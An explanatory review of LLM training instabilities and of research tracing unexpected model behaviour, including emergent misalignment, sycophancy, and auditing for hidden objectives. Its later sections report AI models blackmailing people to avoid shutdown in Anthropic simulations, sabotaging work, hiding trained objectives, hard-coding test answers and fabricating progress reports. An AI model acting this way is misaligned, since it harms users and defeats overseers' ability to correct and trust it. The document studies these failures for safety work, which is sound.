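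new v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

step = η × g / √v

where g is the current gradient and β₂ is often 0.95. If g has long been 0.01 and suddenly becomes 0.1, v takes a while to catch up, and the next step is about four times its usual length. That could push a run past its stability limit for a few steps.

*COPUS* uses this lag to explain spikes that appeared when its developers raised the batch size and learning rate together. The timing fits, but the explanation is doubtful because larger batches average out noise and so usually make gradients smaller. Adam's average would then be too high for a while, which would make steps shorter. The higher learning rate seems a more likely cause. All the spikes in the paper, including some unrelated to batch size, subsided within a few steps.

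### Attention that narrows to a single word

Language models are usually transformers, networks whose attention layers let each token draw information from others. For each token, the layer uses adjustable weights to compute a query and a key, each a list of d numbers. The attention score between two tokens is

score = (query of one token · key of the other) / √d

where the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If a token has scores of 1 and 0 for two others, it gives them 73% and 27% of its attention. If the scores are 10 and 0, it gives the first more than 99.99%. Queries and keys multiply each other, so doubling both makes the scores four times as large.

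Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured how widely the attention was spread:

entropy = −Σ share × log(share)

Attention entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention. In training runs on image, speech and translation tasks, very low entropy tended to accompany an unstable loss.

The team tested whether narrow attention can cause instability by suddenly multiplying all the attention scores in an image classifier by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, early in training, the entropy dropped steeply, the sharpness passed its stability limit and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the entropy fell less, the sharpness stayed under the limit, and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy. The results link attention to the stability limit and show that narrow attention can destabilise a run,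 but a sudden tenfold change is much more extreme than anything in normal training.

Their repair, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

(γ / σ(W)) × W

where σ(W) is the most that W can stretch its input and γ is a number that the network learns. The size of the matrix then changes in a controlled way. The team tried eight combinations of settings for an image classifier, and seven diverged. With σReparam all eight converged, even though the team had also removed some layers that normally help with stability. However, σReparam changes every linear layer, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attention.

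### Reproducing large failures in small models

Earlier teams had seen attention scores grow out of control in very large models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate, which made it possible to study with less compute. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates, which may be why developers who keep the same settings meet the problem only when they scale up.

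Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the attention scores are computed, so large weights can no longer produce enormous scores. With this change, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained well at a learning rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the lowest rate tested.

The team also used measurements from smaller models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did when they trained it. This prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than a successful repair, because it could easily have been wrong. But the paper notes that its experiments concerned slow divergence, not sudden spikes.

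### Kimi K2 and the limits of clipping

In 2025 the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 based a fix on the same explanation. They wanted to use the optimiser Muon because models learn more from each token with it than with Adam, but it made attention scores explode more often. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Ordinary query-key normalisation did not suit their design because the model does not compute all of its keys in full when it generates text.

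*Kimi K2* (2025) describes their alternative, QK-Clip, which works like this:

1. After each training step, find the largest score in every attention head. A layer has many heads, each with its own queries and keys.
2. If the score is 100 or less, do nothing.
3. If it is higher, divide 100 by it and take the square root.
4. Multiply that head's query and key weights by the result.

For a score of 400, the result is √0.25 = 0.5. Halving both sets of weights brings the score back to 100. (Some of Kimi K2's weights needed a slightly different rule because its heads share them.)

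The full model has about a trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. Its largest scores rose to the cap of 100 and fell below it only after about 30% of training, so the clipping did take effect. Training at this scale can therefore be stable with capped scores. We don't know how many spikes the cap prevented, because nobody trained an identical model without it, which would have been extremely expensive.

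High scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished language model. The scores stayed within 1% of that level during further training, and clipping was unnecessary. A warning triggered at a fixed limit of 100 would have been a false alarm, so watching whether scores are growing makes more sense.

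The repairs also have drawbacks. In preliminary runs for *Motif 3* (2026), QK-Clip shrank key weights that several heads shared faster than training could restore them, so the weights fell towards zero. In *YuLan-Mini* (2024), query-key normalisation made training take 34% longer.

Large values have also been linked to instability outside attention. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Its developers found that spikes consistently came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the routing seemed to make them worse. They limited some of these values to the range from −10 to 10 and stopped updating the routing in step with the rest of the network. Both changes improved stability, but the evidence for the explanation is still mostly correlational.

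### Rounding errors that push the same way

Developers do much of the arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format, to save time and memory. BF16 covers a wide range but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, for example, it can represent only multiples of 4. Rounding errors usually do little harm because they cancel out.

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a case where they did not. For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model, had reported that the loss sometimes exploded when they combined BF16 with flash attention, a fast way to compute attention in blocks. Qiu and Yao recorded the exact batches from one failed run and reused them in every test:

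1. They computed attention in one piece instead of in blocks. Training still failed, so the blocks were not to blame.
2. They used flash attention only in the second layer, and training failed. With standard attention in that layer and flash attention everywhere else, it succeeded.
3. They replaced one step in the calculation of the gradients with a mathematically equivalent formula, and training succeeded.
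4. They kept the original formula but computed one of its ingredients, the attention output, in 32 bits. Training succeeded again.
5. They did this for only six of the twelve heads, the ones with unusually large query weights. That was enough.

Qiu and Yao had much better evidence at each stage than the expert who used CNNVis, because they changed one thing and kept the data the same. They then found that, in the steps before the explosion, the rounding errors had a consistent sign and each pushed the query weights in nearly the same direction. The weights grew until the loss exploded. A small change that removed the bias in the rounding made training stable.

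### Different faults, same collapse

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) narrowed down this diagnosis in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*. They rewrote flash attention to vary the precision of each part. All six runs that kept its running totals in BF16 collapsed, while neither of the two runs with 32-bit totals did. The standard FlashAttention-2 software already keeps the totals in 32 bits, and two runs with it were also stable for the 4,900 steps that the team observed. So the problem in these runs was the precision of the running totals, not flash attention in general.

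The team then left the fault in place and corrected the gradients for one part of the network at a time. Across four designs, correcting the query and key gradients prevented collapse in all eight runs. Correcting the gradients of the layers between the attention layers prevented it in only one of eight, and that run stopped improving while its loss was still poor.

They also put a different rounding fault outside the query and key weights. All four runs still collapsed after the query weights had grown out of control. With query-key normalisation, none of four runs collapsed, even though the fault remained.

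The direction of the errors mattered more than their size. All five runs collapsed when the team left the errors unchanged, but none of the four runs collapsed in which the team scrambled the errors' signs, so that errors of the same size tended to cancel.

Like batch normalisation in the CNNVis case, query-key normalisation can therefore stop a collapse without revealing the fault that caused it. Blocking the growth can save a run, but a developer who wants correct arithmetic still has to find the fault.

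### A stable run with wrong gradients

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3. The run looked normal for the first half. Then the gradients grew a thousandfold and the loss drifted upwards, with no crash or error code.

The team froze the model and recalculated the gradients of two attention layers in 32 bits, without changing the model's outputs. The overall gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100, so almost all of it had been numerical error. A known fix for one rounding step then kept training stable to the end.

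The error in the query gradients was still more than twice the size of the correct gradients. Attention scores in the affected layers reached tens of thousands, compared with less than 10 in a run with accurate gradients, and the loss stayed slightly higher than in that run.

The remaining error came from a sum that should have been zero. When a layer calculates how each score should change, the changes for one query add up to exactly zero. As a result, anything that all the keys have in common cancels out. Rounding can break this. In one of the paper's examples, the changes are

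1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0

BF16 rounds the first value to 1, so the values sum to −3/1024 instead of 0. All four keys have 65,536 as their first number, so these numbers' contributions to the gradient should cancel. After the layer's usual scaling by 1/8, the rounding error adds −24 to a gradient that should be 0. The error grows with the size of the keys, which is why it appeared late in training.

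The team's fix, GProj, restores the zero sum after rounding. It reduced the typical error in the query gradients from 219% to 0.34% and gave the same final loss as 32-bit attention. It made each step 4.7% slower.

Zhai's and Wortsman's teams treated growing attention scores as the problem, but in this comparison the growth was partly a result of wrong gradients. The scores grew with the stable but inaccurate software and not with GProj, even though both calculate the model's outputs in the same way. Larger keys then made the gradients worse. Wortsman and colleagues also trained in BF16, so their experiments don't show how much the scores would have grown with more accurate arithmetic.

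### Failures that take a long time to appear

Rounding also seems to explain why a much older fix works. PaLM's developers noticed that output logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, could drift towards extreme values, so they added a small penalty, called z-loss, to limit this drift. Many teams adopted z-loss, but it remained unclear why it helped.

The puzzle is that the drift should be harmless. Adding the same number c to every logit z leaves the probabilities unchanged:

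e^(z₁+c) / (e^(z₁+c) + e^(z₂+c)) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Logits of 1 and 0 give two tokens the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, as logits of 1,001 and 1,000. In BF16, however, 1,001 rounds to 1,000, so the larger logits make the two tokens equally likely.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this explanation on small models with "time-bomb" spikes, their name for failures in which a model trains normally for a long time before the loss rises and never recovers. Adam causes the drift because it scales the updates for common and rare tokens differently. The team trained the same model with three levels of precision in its last layer. The least precise version failed first, the standard mixture of BF16 and 32 bits failed later, and the fully 32-bit version stayed stable. In the failing runs, rounding error grew rapidly before the loss rose.

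They then compared z-loss with two other repairs: subtracting the average drift after every step, and replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser in the last layer. All three kept the rounding error small and prevented the failure. The explanation is convincing because it accounts for several seemingly unrelated repairs, and because changing the precision changed the timing of the failure as predicted. But the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and were trained at unusually high learning rates. The team accepts that spikes in larger models with normal settings may have other causes.

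The experiments also suggest that sudden spikes and slow failures need separate explanations. In five pairs of runs that differed only in whether some normalisation layers had adjustable scales, adding the scales greatly reduced spikes. Slow failures still occurred in models with adjustable scales.

### Collapse in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, an inference engine built for speed generates the answers, and a separate training program calculates the gradients.

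The inference engine and the training program use the same model, but they can disagree about how likely a token was. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes runs that collapsed because of a few such tokens, or even one. The engine might give a token a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave it 0.01, even though the average difference for other tokens in the same answer was only about 0.001. Batches with more of these mismatched tokens tended to have larger gradients and more random output. Some remedies delayed the collapse by only a few steps, but strict filtering kept the mismatched data out of training.

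In mixture-of-experts models, the inference engine and the training program may also send the same token to different experts. The training program then adjusts parameters that had no part in generating the answer. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) tests a fix that records the engine's choice of experts and reuses it in training. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an ordinary run collapsed at step 100, while runs with the fix stayed stable for the full 250 steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar method as crucial for stability.

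Researchers disagree about what makes the mismatch dangerous. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it changes as training proceeds, rather than being constant numerical noise. The paper treats it as an optimisation problem and repeatedly halves the learning rate to fix it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead separates two sources. One is numerical differences, which come from the engine and stay roughly constant. The other is staleness, which means that the training program has updated the model since the engine wrote the answer.

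The two views can be reconciled, because a lower learning rate makes each update smaller and so reduces staleness even if the numerical differences stay the same. That halving the learning rate worked therefore doesn't show that those differences are harmless, just as it didn't identify the fault in OPT-175B. A better test would be to save the model at several points in a run and give both programs the same text and saved parameters. This would remove staleness, so any remaining gap between their outputs would be numerical, and comparing the saved versions would show whether the gap grows before a collapse.

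## Tracing unexpected behaviour in language models to its causes, 2023 to 2026

A language model can behave in ways that nobody intended even if its training ran without a spike or a collapse. Researchers have looked for the causes in the model's internal activity and in the examples and rewards used to train it.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant wrote code with a security hole without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mention praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Betley's team,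 which found the effect by chance, named it emergent misalignment. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Betley had fine-tuned the model for an unrelated experiment and then asked it about its alignment, meaning how well its aims fit what people want.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples contained nearly the same code as the original ones, so the code alone could not be responsible. The two sets differed in the assistant's apparent intent, since it harmed an unsuspecting user in the original examples and helped a student in the educational ones.

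The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley's rates as 20% of answers to 8 selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked the 8 questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

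Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, both of which had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before their other answers got worse.

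Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned after four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% to 35% after training on medical, financial or sports data. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ, but they show that models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters can become misaligned.

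Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on the educational examples used as a control, but showed it mainly when a question contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational. They got a similar result by mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings. A model that does well on the standard test may therefore still have learned to misbehave when certain cues are present. This could also be true of control models that were checked only with that test.

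### What a sparse autoencoder does

The controls show which examples set off the behaviour but not why training on code affects answers about medicine. To find out, researchers examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Single numbers in these lists rarely have a clear meaning. In 2023 several teams began to break the lists down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that they train separately.

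A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths h, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, W, b, D and c are numbers learned in training, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ hᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

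Suppose the activation is (4, 3), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 4 and 3 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Vetter's team used autoencoders of this kind for two of their models, with a limit of 64 active features out of about 131,000.

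Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The label is their interpretation, and it can be wrong even if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method at OpenAI to look for the cause of the effect in GPT-4o. They first showed that it also followed from wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Then they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

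1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that might draw out harmful answers and recorded the average strength of 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much each had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations as the model wrote.
4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving the text coherent.
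5. They read the passages that activated these ten features and labelled them.

Steering replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α controls the strength. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them give fewer. In the main comparison, the increase in this feature alone was enough to distinguish every misaligned model from every aligned one.

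Steering intervenes on the model, so these results are much stronger evidence than a label on a heat map. They show that the direction can control the behaviour. The team's explanation of how training made use of the direction is an inference. According to this explanation, GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Strengthening a villain character would lower the loss on insecure code, because a villain would write such code, but it would also lead the model to give terrible medical advice.

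When the team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which fits this account. But the toxic persona does not explain all of the bad behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full mixture of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model.

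### Testing the persona explanation

Anyone who tests 1,000 features and keeps the ten worst might find some that cause harm by luck. Vetter and colleagues checked for this in three open models by steering with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same group of strongly changed features as the ones they had selected by label. At the best strength for each feature, the random ones produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones. Most selected features did nothing, but one in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning.

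So the labels do carry information, but two other results are evidence against inferring the cause from the comparison alone. The features that had increased most were not the ones with the most effect. And in Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best produced misalignment in a normal model did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned ones. A feature that can cause a behaviour did not necessarily cause it in a particular model, so to explain a fine-tuned model's behaviour, the feature has to pass the test in that model.

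Researchers at OpenAI have since extended the comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied attribution to a model's internal features instead of words or pixels. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that weakened most after training on bad advice. Several were related to a helpful assistant, and steering linked them to good behaviour. The model may therefore have lost some of its helpful-assistant character as well as gained a misaligned one.

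Nadaf intervened during training, which tests more directly what fine-tuning does. He took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never been misaligned, had it process the same text as if a reckless or a cautious speaker had written it, and found a few directions in its activations that distinguished the two. He then fine-tuned the model while removing those directions at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

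Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so this result does not prove that the persona is necessary. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice on one subject can't generalise it to others. To show that the persona causes the spread, an intervention would have to prevent it while leaving the bad advice on the original subject in place. Nadaf's runs on insecure code also failed to reproduce Betley's control. The educational versions gave misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases and the ordinary versions in 1.8% to 5.2%.

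The persona explanation also doesn't fully explain why some training examples cause misalignment and others don't. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. If activating a villain persona were enough, the stories should have had the same effect. The format or the wording must matter, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

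### Persona vectors and suspicious training data

Sparse autoencoders produce millions of features that someone has to search through. Runjin Chen and colleagues took a more direct route in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a project with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method starts with a trait that a person names, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. Another model checks the answers and discards any that don't follow the instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

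v = (average when showing the trait) − (average when avoiding it)

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, where the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. They used 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction. As with features, adding the persona vector v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting v weakens it.

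They also tested when these directions appear. In OLMo-3, an open model with published copies from throughout its training, usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early copies could still steer the finished assistant. This supports one part of OpenAI's account, that the characters are present before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on bad examples works by strengthening them.

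Persona vectors can also flag training examples before anyone trains on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a measure called the projection difference:

projection difference = (a_example − a_model) · v / |v|

where a_example is the average activation on the answer in the training data, and a_model is the average on the answer the model would have given itself. If the two answers lie at 4 and 1 along the evil direction, the difference is 3, and training on that example would probably push the model towards the trait. The textbook notes that the measure catches examples that ordinary content filters miss. That is plausible for insecure code, which contains no offensive words. A flag is still only a prediction, and the way to test it is to remove the flagged examples and train again.

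Wang and colleagues found a similar apparent early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature had already strengthened, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But Dubiński and colleagues later showed that a model trained on 5% insecure code does misbehave when asked to answer in Python strings. The stronger feature may therefore have been a sign of an existing fault that the standard questions missed, which would make it more useful than an early warning.

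Persona vectors, like the concept test TCAV, measure only the traits or concepts that someone has thought to specify. For example, a vector for evil would not have revealed that a model talked too much about goblins.

### Why an update to GPT-4o flattered its users

Explanations that start from training signals can point to something a developer can change. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it praise users excessively, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Three days later the company began to restore the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

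OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

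Restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which change, because OpenAI reversed them all at once. The blame placed on the ratings is inferred from people's tendency to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the update with each change left out in turn, but the account reports no such experiment. If the changes did harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspected, there may be no single root cause.

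The account explains more convincingly why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. But the company's measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, the signal it later suspected of causing the problem. As with the source tag in the horse photographs, a test that shares the fault can't reveal it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

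### The spread of goblins

OpenAI investigated its next odd behaviour more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that most mentions came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

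The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, so they could have caused the goblin mentions without any fault in training. To check the training, OpenAI took pairs of answers to the same task, one with a creature and one without, and compared their rewards. The reward for sounding nerdy gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but the paired answers may have differed in other ways. A playful answer might earn a high score for its jokes and happen to contain a goblin. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would have settled this with little extra work.

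This reward did not by itself explain why goblins also appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, which never received it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions as training went on, and concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to those without. It also proposed a loop in which a rewarded model writes about goblins, the developers reuse its answers as training examples, and the next model writes about them more. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with goblins and gremlins, which the loop requires, but this evidence, like the parallel rise in mentions, is observational.

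The later events don't test the explanation either. Mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that only removed the instructions and didn't change what the model had learned. The company then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction against it in its coding tool, Codex. Even if a later model doesn't have the habit, that won't show whether the reward or the recycled examples mattered more, because OpenAI made both changes together.

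Even so, the goblin explanation is better than the sycophancy one, because it identifies a particular reward and led to a falsifiable prediction that the next model's training examples would be full of creatures.

### Why Claude models blackmailed people in simulations

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which AI agents learned that someone was about to shut them down and found compromising information about that person. Many resorted to blackmail. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the company's chart, in which Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of 100 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models no other way to achieve their goals, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

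In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out three possible causes of Claude 4's blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it. It might have spread from other training, such as in technical skills. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous machines. The team concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail scenarios involved an agent using tools.

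The researchers tested this mainly by giving Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measuring how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
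| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The second row does not fit the simplest version of the gap explanation well. If the model misbehaved because it had never seen such situations, 10,000 examples of good conduct in them should have helped a lot. Yet the training that worked best contained no agents or tools, so a lack of examples of the right action in the right setting was not the main problem. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons given for an action matter more than the action, which fits the table well.

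Other experiments bear on the idea that Claude fell back on old science fiction stories. In a sabotage scenario, misbehaviour was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's principles and new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that such text can change the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused it. A fix can work without addressing the original cause, as batch normalisation can rescue a training run whatever the fault. Testing whether science fiction was the cause would require training a model from the start without such stories.

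The case against the other two explanations is also incomplete. The team ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model and took the resulting improvement in behaviour as evidence that the existing training was not the cause. But they used only tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so the improvement counts against the first explanation but provides almost no evidence about the second, which concerned other kinds of training.

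Anthropic's results illustrate the difference between a symptom and its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training, scored 0% on the same tests and misbehaved far less often in unrelated situations. A developer who looked only at blackmail would have thought the two models equally good. Later the same year, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

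### Hidden faults and the people looking for them

Each of these investigations began with people observing a model's behaviour, rather than with an alert from an internal tool. Betley asked his model a question, users and employees noticed the flattery and the goblins, and Anthropic's researchers built scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it at will and had the model from before the fine-tuning. They also repeated the first step of their comparison using only the fine-tuning examples, without the questions that draw out harmful answers. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had increased most, but someone who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have had to pick them out of that list.

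Auditing games test whether researchers can find a fault that another group has hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and trained it not to admit this. Three of four teams found the aim. That is encouraging, but one fault and four teams are too few to estimate reliably how often audits miss a fault, and researchers can't reuse the game once the players know the answer.

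In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

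| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing answers that begin with chosen words, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

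The agent missed nearly two thirds of the faults using conversation alone, and still missed 42% with the best tool. The three best tools work without access to the model's internals.

Internal access helped only with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Five internal tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they had one clear success on a model that was sceptical about AI regulation. Conversation alone revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding the autoencoder's features raised this to 8, but having the model continue raw text revealed it in 15.

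The investigating agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of test inputs and outputs. The agent saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because they then reported faults they did not have. A stronger agent might use the same evidence better, so these results may understate how useful the internal tools are.

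*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, raises the broader objection that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on a test called AxBench. Wang and colleagues, however, made faster progress with them than with simpler methods. These findings can both be true if autoencoders are good at suggesting what to test but poor at most other jobs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to turn activations into readable text, because the outputs of earlier tools are still hard to interpret.

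There are also reasons to distrust the success rates. Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, so the rates don't show how often an agent would report a fault in a normal model. Agents also got ten guesses, which is generous when many of the faults are familiar kinds of bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted faults easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

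### Finding faults through users' reactions

OpenAI has tried to find accidental faults by looking at how people respond to them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. These models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. Other steps grouped the problems to find patterns.

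In one conversation, a user who had felt an earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT repeatedly described a different earthquake. In another, ChatGPT said it would work in the background and made up progress reports. In a third, a user asked for code to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant, and the code deleted whole rows. The fault became apparent only when the user complained, so a test of the answer alone would probably have missed it.

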